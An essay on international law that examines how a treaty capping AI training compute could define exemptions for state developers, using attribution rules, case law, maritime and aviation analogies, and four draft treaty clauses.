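Governments already know these tests. Chen and colleagues point out that states routinely cite the attribution rules before international tribunals, and that a United Nations compilation of April 2025 added 88 decisions referring to the ILC Articles. A new definition of "state AI" would have no case law, so the parties would have to argue over what it means.

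Under these tests, a government also couldn't exempt a private company merely by calling it a national laboratory in speeches. Because the same tests apply to every state, negotiators wouldn't need separate definitions for American and Chinese companies.

The best argument for using the attribution tests to decide exemptions is consistency. If the same test decides both exemption and responsibility, a government can't call a developer part of the state when it wants a larger model and a private business when that model does harm abroad.

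Using attribution outside the law of responsibility has some precedent. Chen and colleagues note that it helps decide whether a state may lawfully take countermeasures or act in self-defence, and can inform domestic regulation. But countermeasures and self-defence are still responses to another state's wrong.

A closer comparison is the question of whether a public body may bring a claim as if it were a private party. The European Court of Human Rights developed its own test of whether a body is non-governmental and may therefore complain to it. Investment tribunals disagree on how to decide whether a state-owned company may sue as a private investor. Some use a separate test, while others apply the attribution rules, although the International Law Commission did not write them for that purpose. The attribution rules can therefore be borrowed for other purposes, but courts and tribunals have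 not always chosen to do so.

### Exempting a developer or a training run

Courts mostly use the tests to decide whether particular conduct was the state's. In *Mallén*, a case the International Law Commission cites, a claims commission of Mexico and the United States considered two acts by the same official. It attributed to the state the act he committed in his official capacity, even though he had abused his position, but not the one he committed privately.

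That is a sensible way to deal with past injuries, but people need to know in advance whether an exemption applies, and the answer has to hold for some time. A chip supplier needs to know whether it may fill an order, and an inspector needs to know whether she may enter a building. Both would find it hard to deal with a developer that counted as the state for one project and as a private company for the next.

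Organ status avoids this problem because it covers everything a body does in its official capacity. But few developers are state organs, and the other tests concern particular acts.

Negotiators could exempt training runs instead of developers. A cap applies to each run separately, so inspectors would only need to know whether a given run was the state's. Investment arbitration suggests that judging a specific activity can work even when the formal question is a company's status. In *Beijing Urban Construction*, the tribunal had to decide whether a Chinese state-owned company could sue Yemen as a private investor. It looked at what the company was doing on the airport project in dispute rather than its general place in China's economy.

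This answers the objection for the cap, but works less well for duties that outlast a run, such as registering chips, guarding copies of a model or admitting inspectors to a data centre. One data centre might host an exempt run and an ordinary run in the same week, and inspectors could hardly check the ordinary run without seeing something of the exempt one. If negotiators borrowed the effective control test, they would do better to lift only the cap and leave the other duties in place.

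### Deciding before the run starts

Judges apply the tests to past events. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2007 on killings committed in 1995. A training run may last only a few months, and a ruling that it was not exempt comes too late if the developer has finished the model and sent copies to its customers.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, treats a related question, how to tell whether a company's violation has government backing, as an open problem. It suggests reporting requirements, because a host government or cloud provider may reasonably be expected to notice a violation sooner than an international inspectorate. Such reports could help after a breach, but they are less useful for deciding an exemption, because the reporting government gains if the run counts as its own.

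The best solution is to require a government to claim a run as its own before the run starts. The government would name the developer, state the run's size, identify the officials in charge and hand over the order they gave. The treaty's technical body would then have a fixed period, perhaps sixty days, to object. A run that no government claimed in time would not be exempt, so a government could not exempt a finished run by adopting it under Article 11.

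Organ status is fairly easy to check before a run, since the developer's statute, budget and chain of command already exist. Effective control is harder to check in advance, because it includes control over how the run proceeds and ends. Officials can show only that they have the power to control the run, but in *Nicaragua* the court wanted evidence that the United States had actually used such power.

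Approval under the effective control test could therefore only be provisional. Inspectors would have to monitor the run to see whether officials actually made the decisions. If the evidence was unclear, they could follow the steps that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes for suspected violations. They would first request clarification, then investigate. If that failed, they could demand more intrusive checks on a narrow point, a temporary pause of the computing cluster, or partial penalties.

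Procedure can solve most of the timing problem, but it reduces the secrecy that may be the main attraction of an exemption by owner. A government would have to reveal how it manages the project, and do so for the very runs it most wants to hide.

### When a state wants the conduct to be its own

Under a state-owner exemption, the state would assert its link to the conduct, and other members would have to disprove it. Lawyers designed the attribution rules to stop states from denying such links, so the rules contain few safeguards against a state that creates a link to qualify for the exemption.

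- **Article 4.** The International Law Commission wrote that where a state's own law characterises a body as an organ, "no difficulty will arise". That is true when the state is admitting something against its interest. Under an exemption, a parliament could pass a short act declaring its leading developer a government agency, and leave the managers, shareholders and products as they were.
- **Article 7.** Disobedience doesn't break the link, so if a ministry's laboratory ignored an order to stay below the cap, its run would still be exempt.
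- **Article 8.** A specific instruction is enough to attribute the conduct it covers. A ministry could instruct a company to carry out a run that the company had already planned and paid for.

The evidence would be unreliable too. Tribunals give weight to orders and minutes partly because officials rarely write them to incriminate their own government. Officials who wanted an exemption would have a strong reason to write orders and minutes that supported it.

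The first government in the dispute imagined at the start fails international courts' tests for state responsibility, but it could pass them before the next run by sending the company a letter.

Governments have sometimes sought to claim conduct as their own under international law, because officials can escape a foreign prosecution if their acts were acts of the state. The closest precedent is *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), a case between Djibouti and France at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). French judges had summoned Djibouti's public prosecutor and its head of national security over allegations that they had pressured witnesses in a murder inquiry. Djibouti argued that the state, not the two men, had to answer for acts they performed in office.

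France replied that this would be "devastating", because any official could then avoid prosecution by asserting that he had been doing his job. Djibouti accepted that there should be no presumption either way, and that someone had to verify concretely whether the acts were official. The court found that nobody had done so. It also noted that Djibouti had never told the French courts that the acts were its own, and it rejected the claim.

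The judgment added a condition that would suit an exemption well, because it ties protection to liability. A state that wants immunity for one of its organs is expected to notify the other state, and when it tells a foreign court to stop proceedings for that reason, it "is assuming responsibility" for any internationally wrongful act in issue that the organ committed.

### What the claim should cost

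Negotiators could apply the same principle to developers, so that a state claiming a developer as its own would accept responsibility for all of that developer's conduct. This goes further than the ICJ, which spoke only of the act in issue. But a narrower promise would be too easy to give, because a government could accept responsibility for the training run, which the exemption has made lawful, and disown whatever the model's agents did a year later. The responsibility should therefore last as long as anyone uses the model.

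The idea has some support in existing law. The International Law Commission wrote that a state which directs or controls a group may "in effect assume responsibility for their conduct". A government that wanted its developer treated as a state organ for the cap would also accept the usual legal consequences, including responsibility for the developer's commercial business.

Having to answer for a developer's conduct would burden a government more if it falsely claimed to run the developer, because it would be responsible for decisions that other people make. A government that really runs the developer can stop it from releasing an unsafe agent.

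Whether the threat of legal responsibility would deter false claims depends on how likely a government is to be held responsible. Attributing conduct to a state does not establish that the conduct breached an international obligation. Even if OpenAI had been part of the US government, Australia would have struggled to name an obligation that the intrusion into its health portal breached. An injured state would also need a tribunal with jurisdiction over the case.

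Suppose an exemption is worth $5 billion to a government. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the developer will do $20 billion of damage abroad and, if it does, a 20% chance that a tribunal will make the government pay in full. The expected cost of claiming the exemption is 0.1 × 0.2 × $20 billion = $400 million, so the government claims it. If the treaty gave a tribunal compulsory jurisdiction and required payment whether or not the developer's conduct broke any other rule, the chance of payment might rise to 90%. The expected cost would then be $1.8 billion, still well below the exemption's value.

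If the exemption were worth just $1 billion, only the stricter rule would deter a government from claiming it. But a government that thinks its security depends on having the most capable models will value the exemption very highly, and will probably claim it for the developer the cap was most meant to restrain.

Lost business might do more than legal liability to deter governments from formally declaring a company part of the state. The company could expect more exclusions like the US order against DeepSeek, which foreign governments could impose at once, without going to a tribunal. The lost sales could outweigh the benefit of a bigger model for a developer with large foreign sales, but would matter much less to one that sells mainly at home.

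Making governments answer for the developers they claim as their own would also give them a reason to take control of those developers. Once a government did so, its false claim would become true, and a treaty meant to limit training would be rewarding governments for taking over AI companies.

On balance, it is worth requiring states to accept responsibility for the conduct of any developer they claim as their own, but this requirement can't replace verification. It would discourage casual claims and give injured states a government to hold responsible. It probably wouldn't stop a determined government from claiming its leading developer.

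### Which threshold to borrow

A strict test would exempt few developers, but negotiators could choose a looser one that could exempt many, because they would not have to use the threshold that courts use for responsibility. Cassese's 2007 reply to the International Court, *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, records the court's view that "logic does not require the same test" for classifying a war and for holding a state responsible. An exemption is also a kind of classification, so negotiators could adopt the looser test, overall control.

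A dissenting judge in the ICJ (2007) genocide case argued that the looser test, overall control, is more appropriate when a state and a private group share the objective of committing international crimes. The judge gave this as a reason to hold more states responsible. But governments and their leading AI companies often share the aim of building the most capable models, so an exemption whose test loosened whenever they shared an aim would free the developers that other members worry about most.

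A strict test is the better choice for an exemption because it would protect the other members from training runs outside the cap, whereas in the law of responsibility it protects a state from having to answer for other people's acts. The protection for other members would be limited, since a government willing to give orders and supervise the work can meet even a strict test.

### Four developers and seventeen training runs

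Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. One member state has four developers, which together plan seventeen runs above the cap.

- The Defence Laboratory belongs to the defence ministry. Its 400 staff are soldiers and civil servants, and the ministry orders and supervises each of its two planned runs.
- Alder is a private company with annual revenue of $8 billion, of which $400 million, or 5%, comes from defence contracts. It plans six runs.
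- Birch belongs entirely to the state but sells to ordinary businesses, which provide nearly all of its $3 billion revenue. Its managers choose what to train, and they plan four runs.
- Cedar is a private company that plans five runs. The government has ordered one of them, set its size, and kept the power to approve changes and decide when it ends. Officials use that power throughout the run.

The table shows how many runs each test would exempt if applied on its own. It includes majority ownership for comparison because that is the obvious alternative, although it is not an attribution test.

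| Developer and planned runs | Organ status | Governmental authority | Effective control | Overall control | Majority ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence Laboratory (2) | Yes: 2 | Not applicable to an organ: 0 | Yes: 2 | Yes: 2 | Yes: 2 |
| Alder (6) | No: 0 | No: 0 | No: 0 | No: 0 | No: 0 |
| Birch (4) | No: 0 | No: 0 | No: 0 | Probably no: 0 | Yes: 4 |
| Cedar (5) | No: 0 | No: 0 | Yes, for the ordered run: 1 | Unclear: 0, 1 or 5 | No: 0 |
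| **Exempt runs out of 17** | **2** | **0** | **3** | **2, 3 or 7** | **6** |

The governmental authority test in Article 5 would exempt none of the four developers. It applies only to bodies that are not state organs, so it excludes the Defence Laboratory. It also excludes the other three, because training a model does not involve exercising public power over anyone. Negotiators who copied all the attribution rules into a treaty would therefore gain very little from Article 5.

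Alder is not exempt under any of the tests. Its defence contracts make the government only a modest customer. Even if they provided 60% of Alder's revenue, that alone would not show that officials controlled a run.

The state owns most of Birch, but Birch's training runs are not attributable to the state. The state could direct Birch's work but has left it to the managers, so the runs are Birch's own conduct, like the contract termination in *Tulip*. A majority ownership test would still exempt all four runs. Birch could then sell models trained above the cap to customers Alder also competes for, even though both companies do the same work.

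Cedar is the hardest case for overall control because the answer depends on what counts as the controlled group. If the group is the project team, only the ordered run is exempt. If the group is the whole company, either all five runs are exempt or none is, depending on whether supervising one project is enough to control the company. Overall control, the looser test, is therefore also less predictable for a company with several projects.

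Majority ownership is by far the easiest test to apply, since anyone with access to a share register can check it. But it exempts twice as many runs as effective control, and it does not exempt the run Cedar was ordered to carry out, which was the only run by a private company that the government really conducted.

These totals hold only if the government doesn't change its relations with the developers. Under the effective control test, it begins with three exempt runs. As sole owner of Birch, it could order and supervise that company's four runs, which would bring the total to seven. Doing the same for Cedar's other four runs would bring it to eleven, and doing so at Alder would bring it to seventeen. The government wouldn't have to buy any shares. If proper supervision took ten officials per run, the fourteen extra runs would require 140 officials, a small expense for a government that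 cares about AI.

The strict test therefore gives the other members less protection than the first count suggests. It would require the government to do real work for each exemption, and inspectors could check whether it had. But it would not limit the number of exempt runs, so the treaty would have to set any such limit separately.

### One training run, two models

Suppose Cedar and the ministry want to share the ordered run. The ministry needs a model for planning military logistics, and Cedar wants a chatbot to sell. Both can start from the same base model, which takes 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, five times the cap. The ministry's version then needs another 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and Cedar's needs another 3 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

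The dispute is only about the base run. Neither adaptation would be a problem by itself, because each is below the cap and below the stricter limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations that Scher and colleagues propose for further training of an existing model.

If officials controlled the base run from start to finish, it is exempt under the effective control test. Cedar then has a commercial model built with five times the computing power that Alder may use. If Cedar controlled the base run and the ministry controlled only the military adaptation, the base run breaks the cap. The ministry's control could exempt only the adaptation, which was never forbidden.

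Dividing the run between them in proportion to what each paid could let Cedar get around the cap, though it might seem fairer. If the ministry paid 90% of the cost, Cedar's share would be 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or half the cap, and would look lawful. But both models benefit from the whole run, so Cedar would have a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations while only a tenth of them counted against it. Other companies would soon look for a ministry willing to pay 90% of the cost.

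The law of attribution helps little in dividing the run. In *Mallén*, the claims commission could separate the official's public act from his private one because they were two acts, but the base run is a single act with two purposes. A court deciding on responsibility could hold the state responsible for the run without asking whether it was also Cedar's act. The International Law Commission accepted that the same conduct may be attributable to several states at once, and it left the responsibility of private bodies outside the Articles. An exemption requires somebody to choose, because the same run can't be both subject to the cap and exempt from it.

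The most workable answer is to exempt the base run only while the state keeps the base model, and every version of it, for its own use. If Cedar sold a version, the whole run would count against the cap. The ministry could still pay Cedar for its work, but Cedar would have to train its chatbot separately, with no more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Even that would leave Cedar with an advantage, because its engineers would remember what they had learned from the larger run. The treaty would also have to forbid Cedar from training its chatbot on the exempt model's output. Otherwise, Cedar could use distillation to give the chatbot much of the capability it had promised not to sell.

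## What other definitions could a treaty use?

A treaty could exempt a model only while the state keeps it for its own use, which would resemble an existing rule for ships. Under other laws, what counts as the state's depends on the service an aircraft performs, the authority an agency exercises or the purpose of an AI system. None of the main examples relies on ownership alone.

### Ships on government service

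Article 236 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea exempts some vessels and aircraft from the convention's rules on protecting the marine environment. The exemption covers warships, naval auxiliaries, and other vessels and aircraft that a state owns or operates, if they are "used, for the time being, only on government non-commercial service".

A state-owned tanker that carries oil for sale must therefore follow the environmental rules, but a government research ship does not have to. If the government hired the research ship out to a mining company for a month, the ship would lose its exemption for that month.

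The exemption is also incomplete. Article 236 still requires a state to take measures to ensure that its exempt vessels act consistently with the convention as far as is "reasonable and practicable". Under Article 31, if a warship or other non-commercial government ship breaks the rules on passage through another country's waters, its own state is responsible for the resulting damage (FCDO 1999).

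An AI treaty could copy this combination of ownership and use, but models differ from ships in two ways. First, a ship does one job at a time, whereas a ministry and a bank can use copies of the same model at once. The word "only" would therefore have to cover every copy. Second, a ship that returns to trade has to follow the environmental rules again, but nobody can undo a training run that exceeded the cap, so the treaty would have to specify what happens if the state later sells the model.

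### Aircraft in military, customs and police service

The Chicago Convention of 1944 (United Nations, 1948) governs civil aviation and does not apply to state aircraft. Under Article 3, state aircraft are those "used in military, customs and police services". The article doesn't mention ownership, so a state-owned airline that carries tourists flies civil aircraft. A private jet could become a state aircraft if an air force hired it for a military mission.

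State aircraft are exempt from the convention's rules, but they may not fly over or land in another member's territory without its permission. An AI treaty could similarly forbid anyone to sell, release or operate an exempt model in another member state without that state's consent. A government would then have a reason not to claim an exemption for a model its developer hoped to export. Unlike a rule on compensation, this restriction would apply without anyone having to prove damage.

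Governments have not applied the aircraft definition consistently. ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"*, by the staff of the UN's civil aviation agency, reports that the international federation of airline pilots complained of "clear indications of a lack of uniform application" of Article 3. The federation worried about crews who fly state aircraft on military, police or customs work that otherwise looks like ordinary civil transport.

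National law can also define a country's own state aircraft differently from foreign ones. An Act published by the Australian Government (1960) counted Australian aircraft as state aircraft only if they belonged to the Defence Force or a member of the force commanded them on duty. For other countries' aircraft, it used the convention's list of military, customs and police services. So a foreign customs plane was a state aircraft, but an Australian one was not unless it met the Defence Force test. If an AI treaty left "government use" to national law, a member state could define it differently for its own developers and for foreign ones.

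### Agencies that exercise sovereign authority

The *United Nations Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and their Property* limits when one state's courts may hear a case against another state. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2004, but it was not in force in September 2024.

The convention's definition of "State" includes the organs of government. It also includes agencies and other entities to the extent that they are "entitled to perform and are actually performing acts in the exercise of sovereign authority" (Dutch government, 2010). An agency therefore counts as part of the state only when it has sovereign authority and is using it. Article 5 of the ILC Articles sets a similar test but requires that the authority come from the state's law.

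The immunity definition is narrow because governments benefit when a court treats an agency as part of the state. That narrowness would also suit an exemption, because a government that claims one benefits in the same way. But an AI treaty that copied the definition would exempt hardly any developer outside the government itself, because training a model involves no sovereign authority.

A state-owned company may also claim a status that its government doesn't support. Orrick's *No Immunity for Chinese SOEs in the Hong Kong Courts* describes a 2017 case in which China National Coal Group argued that its assets were immune from enforcement of an arbitration award. The Chinese State Council's office for Hong Kong affairs didn't support the argument in its letter, and the judge rejected it. The judge accepted that bodies controlled by China's central government have immunity in Hong Kong, but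 held that state-owned enterprises ordinarily don't when they do business. An AI developer might likewise claim an exemption that its government doesn't want to defend, so a treaty should let only governments claim one.

### A state-owned builder at Sana'a airport

ICSID's *Decision on Jurisdiction* (2017) in *Beijing Urban Construction v. Yemen* shows how a tribunal can consider a company's project separately from who owns the company. ICSID, the World Bank's centre for arbitration between states and foreign investors, doesn't hear disputes between two states, so Yemen sought dismissal by arguing that the Chinese company was in effect the Chinese state.

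Yemen's civil aviation authority hired Beijing Urban Construction in February 2006 to build an airport terminal for about $114.7 million. The company alleged that in July 2009 Yemeni forces assaulted and detained its employees and kept it off the site. It said the authority then gave notice to end the contract because the work had stopped. Yemen replied that the company had performed badly.

Both sides accepted the *Broches test*, named after Aron Broches, who led the drafting of the ICSID Convention. Under this test, a state-owned company can bring a claim unless it was acting as the state's agent or performing governmental functions. Yemen argued that Beijing Urban Construction did both, even in work that looked commercial. The company answered that only its role in the airport project mattered, citing the words "in the particular instance" in Article 5 of the ILC Articles.

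The tribunal agreed with the company, although China owned all of it. Beijing Urban Construction had won the work in a tender against Saudi and Turkish companies and was acting as an ordinary contractor. The tribunal thought the Chinese government's ultimate power over the company was too remote from the airport project to matter. It allowed the case to continue, as IISD's *ICSID tribunal affirms jurisdiction over dispute between Chinese construction firm and Yemen* reports.

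Negotiators could apply the idea of an agent to training runs. An agent normally works for another's benefit and at another's risk. Inspectors could therefore look at who pays if a run goes over budget, who owns the finished model and who keeps the income from it. A developer that bears the losses and keeps the profits is probably acting for itself, even if the state owns all its shares.

### AI laws that depend on purpose

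The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. By September 2026 only the European Union had deposited one, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024), each party must apply the convention to AI activities by "public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". Parties must also address the risks from other private actors, but they can choose how. Each party explains its choice in a declaration, which it may change at any time.

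The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) gives these words a wide meaning, though it is an aid to readers and not an authoritative interpretation. Public authorities include public-law bodies at every level and private entities that exercise official authority. The report also covers private actors who work under a contract with a public authority. Under Article 8 of the ILC Articles, by contrast, a contract does not make a private actor's conduct attributable to the state unless it amounts to instructions, direction or control.

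The wide meaning makes sense in the convention because it brings more activities under the convention's duties. In an exemption, it would free more activities from the treaty's duties. The prototypes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreed to build for the Pentagon might all be exempt, even if no official controlled the training.

The convention is close to the reverse of a state-owner exemption, because governments must follow its principles in full but may choose lighter measures for private companies. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, traces this to the negotiations. American officials wanted to regulate only public uses of AI, partly because Congress was still debating its own approach to the private sector. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed them in seeking flexibility on companies. The European Union accepted a looser text, hoping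 that more countries would join. Hoxtell expects the exemptions for private companies and national security to make the convention less effective.

Two other exclusions depend on purpose. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law. The explanatory report adds that this exemption applies "regardless of the type of entities" involved. The convention excludes national defence altogether, using wording from the organisation's founding statute. If a system has both security and civilian uses, the convention still covers the civilian ones.

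A treaty with a training cap could not copy the convention's whole scope, because Article 3 also excludes most research and development on systems not yet available for use, and most training runs happen at that stage.

The EU's AI Act goes further in making the owner irrelevant. Article 2(3), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity". *Recital 24* in the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, confirms that the entity may be public or private, so the exclusion applies to state-owned developers and private contractors on the same terms.

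The word "exclusively" prevents a company from exempting a commercial chatbot by also selling it to an army. But "national security" is harder to define. An article on Verfassungsblog about this exception warns that national security is difficult to separate from public security, which the exception does not cover. For example, a system that searches for terrorists might serve both.

A purpose test is even harder to apply to training, because a general-purpose model has many uses and its developer may not have chosen among them. A government could sincerely intend a model for its army when training starts, then decide a year later to license it to hospitals.

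### Three models under six definitions

The table shows which models a training cap would not cover if negotiators turned each definition into an exemption. The Council of Europe's convention appears twice because its phrase about public authorities and its exclusions for security and defence would have different effects.

| Definition | A public weather service's forecasting model | A state-owned company's commercial chatbot | A private contractor's targeting model for an army |
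|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea, Article 236 | Exempt, unless the service sells its forecasts | Not exempt | Exempt if the state owns or operates the model |
| Chicago Convention, Article 3 | Not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt while in military service |
| State Immunities Convention, Article 2 | Exempt if the service is an organ of government | Not exempt | Doubtful, because training involves little or no sovereign authority |
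| Council of Europe: public authorities and those acting for them | Exempt | Probably not exempt, unless the company is a public-law body | Exempt if it is built under a contract with the army |
| Council of Europe: national security and defence | Not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt if it has no other use |

None of the definitions would clearly exempt the state-owned company's chatbot, so a government that wanted an exemption for its commercial developers would have to ask for a broader one than these laws contain.

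### Four clauses for an AI treaty

Negotiators could refer to the general law of attribution, list the exempt developers, make governments accept responsibility for them, or adapt the rule for ships. The clauses below illustrate these options for a treaty with a training cap and a technical body that inspects data centres.

#### The attribution tests by reference

> The training limit does not apply to a run that is an act of a Party under Article 4 or Article 8 of the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. A run qualifies under Article 8 only if the Party has effective control of all of it, and an instruction alone is not enough.

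The clause's last sentence would stop a government from exempting a training run by sending the company a letter. The clause leaves out Article 5, which would exempt very little training.

Disputes would need a tribunal whose decisions bind the parties, with a deadline of perhaps sixty days. The Council of Europe's convention lets its parties negotiate or choose another peaceful method, and a developer could finish a training run before they reached a settlement. The government would have to prove that the developer was a state organ or that officials controlled the run from start to finish.

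This clause fails if a government is willing to put its officials in charge of many runs. The exemption could also grow without an amendment, because if international courts later adopted a looser test of control, a tribunal might read the reference to Article 8 as including it. Negotiators could prevent this by fixing the meaning of the tests as of the date of signature. But the test for exemption might then come to differ from the test for responsibility, and the main reason to borrow the tests was to keep the two the same.

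Governments that doubt parts of the ILC Articles, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, might also object to writing any of them into a treaty.

#### A declared list of developers

> The training limit does not apply to a developer named in Annex A. Each Party may name two developers. An entry takes effect after ninety days unless a third of the other Parties object.

The ICSID Convention offers a small precedent for defining state agencies by designation. It lets an agency take part in arbitration if its state has "designated" it to the arbitration centre, so nobody has to infer the agency's status from its budget or its board. But designation under the convention exposes an agency to claims, so a state has little reason to designate too many. A place on an exemption list would be valuable, so states would have more reason to list too many.

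The other parties would settle disputes about a new entry by objecting or staying silent. After that, the technical body would only have to check that the listed organisation was the one doing the training. The government would not need to prove that it owned or controlled the developer, though the parties could demand information about the developer before deciding.

A list would show chip suppliers and inspectors clearly which developers are exempt. It would also limit the number of exempt developers, which the attribution tests can't do. A treaty with ten members could have no more than twenty exempt developers.

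The weakness is that the decision would be political. Two rival governments could agree not to object to each other's leading companies, even if those companies were fully private. A listed developer could also hire an unlisted developer's staff, take over its data centres, and then train models for the whole national industry.

The parties would therefore have to limit computing power as well as the list of named developers. Even a limit might allow a great deal of computing. If each of the twenty developers could use 10<sup>26</sup> operations a year, together they could use 2 × 10<sup>27</sup>, enough for 2,000 training runs at a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations each.

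#### A declaration with full responsibility

> A Party may declare a developer to be its own. The training limit then does not apply to that developer. The Party is responsible for everything the developer does while the declaration is in force, and must compensate other Parties for any damage caused by models the developer trained in that time, even after the declaration ends.

Under this clause, the government's declaration settles whether the developer is exempt, and no other party can block it. A tribunal with compulsory jurisdiction would decide claims for compensation. The injured state would have to prove that one of the developer's models caused it damage, but not that officials controlled the developer or that anyone was careless.

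The rule on damage by government ships supports making a privileged state pay for the harm it causes. The declarations under the Council of Europe's convention are a less suitable model, because parties can change them at any time. If a treaty allowed this, a government could declare a developer its own on the day a training run started and withdraw the declaration before the model reached the public. The clause therefore keeps the government responsible for the model afterwards.

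Proving which model caused the damage could be very difficult. If the developer publishes the model's files, thousands of people can copy and alter them, and an attacker may leave no trace of the version used. The treaty could require exempt developers to keep records of their models' use, but those records wouldn't cover copies on other people's computers.

A rich government may also accept the price, and no payment could repair the catastrophe that Scher and colleagues fear from superintelligent AI.

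#### State ownership with exclusive government use

> The training limit does not apply to a run if a Party owns the resulting model and only that Party's public authorities use the model, its copies and any model derived from it, and only for non-commercial purposes. If anyone else uses any of these, the whole run counts against the limit.

This clause adapts Article 236 to AI models, which can be copied. The state must own the model, but it need not own the company that trained it. A model that a private company trained for a ministry could be exempt if the company handed over every copy. A state-owned company that sold access to its models would get no exemption.

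The technical body would decide disputes about the facts, and a tribunal would hear appeals on the meaning of the clause. The government would have to show who owned the model, where each copy was and who had access to it. Inspectors might be able to check access records without reading what officials asked the model to do. That would protect some secrets, but the government would still have to admit that the model existed.

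Limiting use to public authorities matters because "non-commercial" alone is not strict enough. A ministry could give national companies free access to an exempt model and argue that it had sold nothing. A contractor that operates the model inside a ministry is a harder case, but the treaty could allow this if the contractor worked only on the ministry's tasks and kept no copy of the model.

Some leaks would be hard to detect, including secret distillation by the company that trained the model. If a foreign spy stole and used a copy, the clause would put the government in breach even if it had been careful. This would give governments a strong reason to protect their models, though it may seem harsh.

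More seriously, two governments could obey the clause and still race to build dangerous military models. Their models would stay out of commercial use, but the cap would not slow either government down. As in Article 236, the treaty could at least keep its safety, security and reporting duties in force for exempt models as far as government work allowed. It would also need a separate limit on the computing power each state could use for exempt runs.

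With those additions, this is the best of the four clauses for limiting who benefits from an exemption. A government couldn't satisfy it by changing a company's legal form or signing an order, and the evidence about copies and users would still be available after training ended. Negotiators could also make the state pay for damage caused by its exempt models, since it alone would be allowed to use them.
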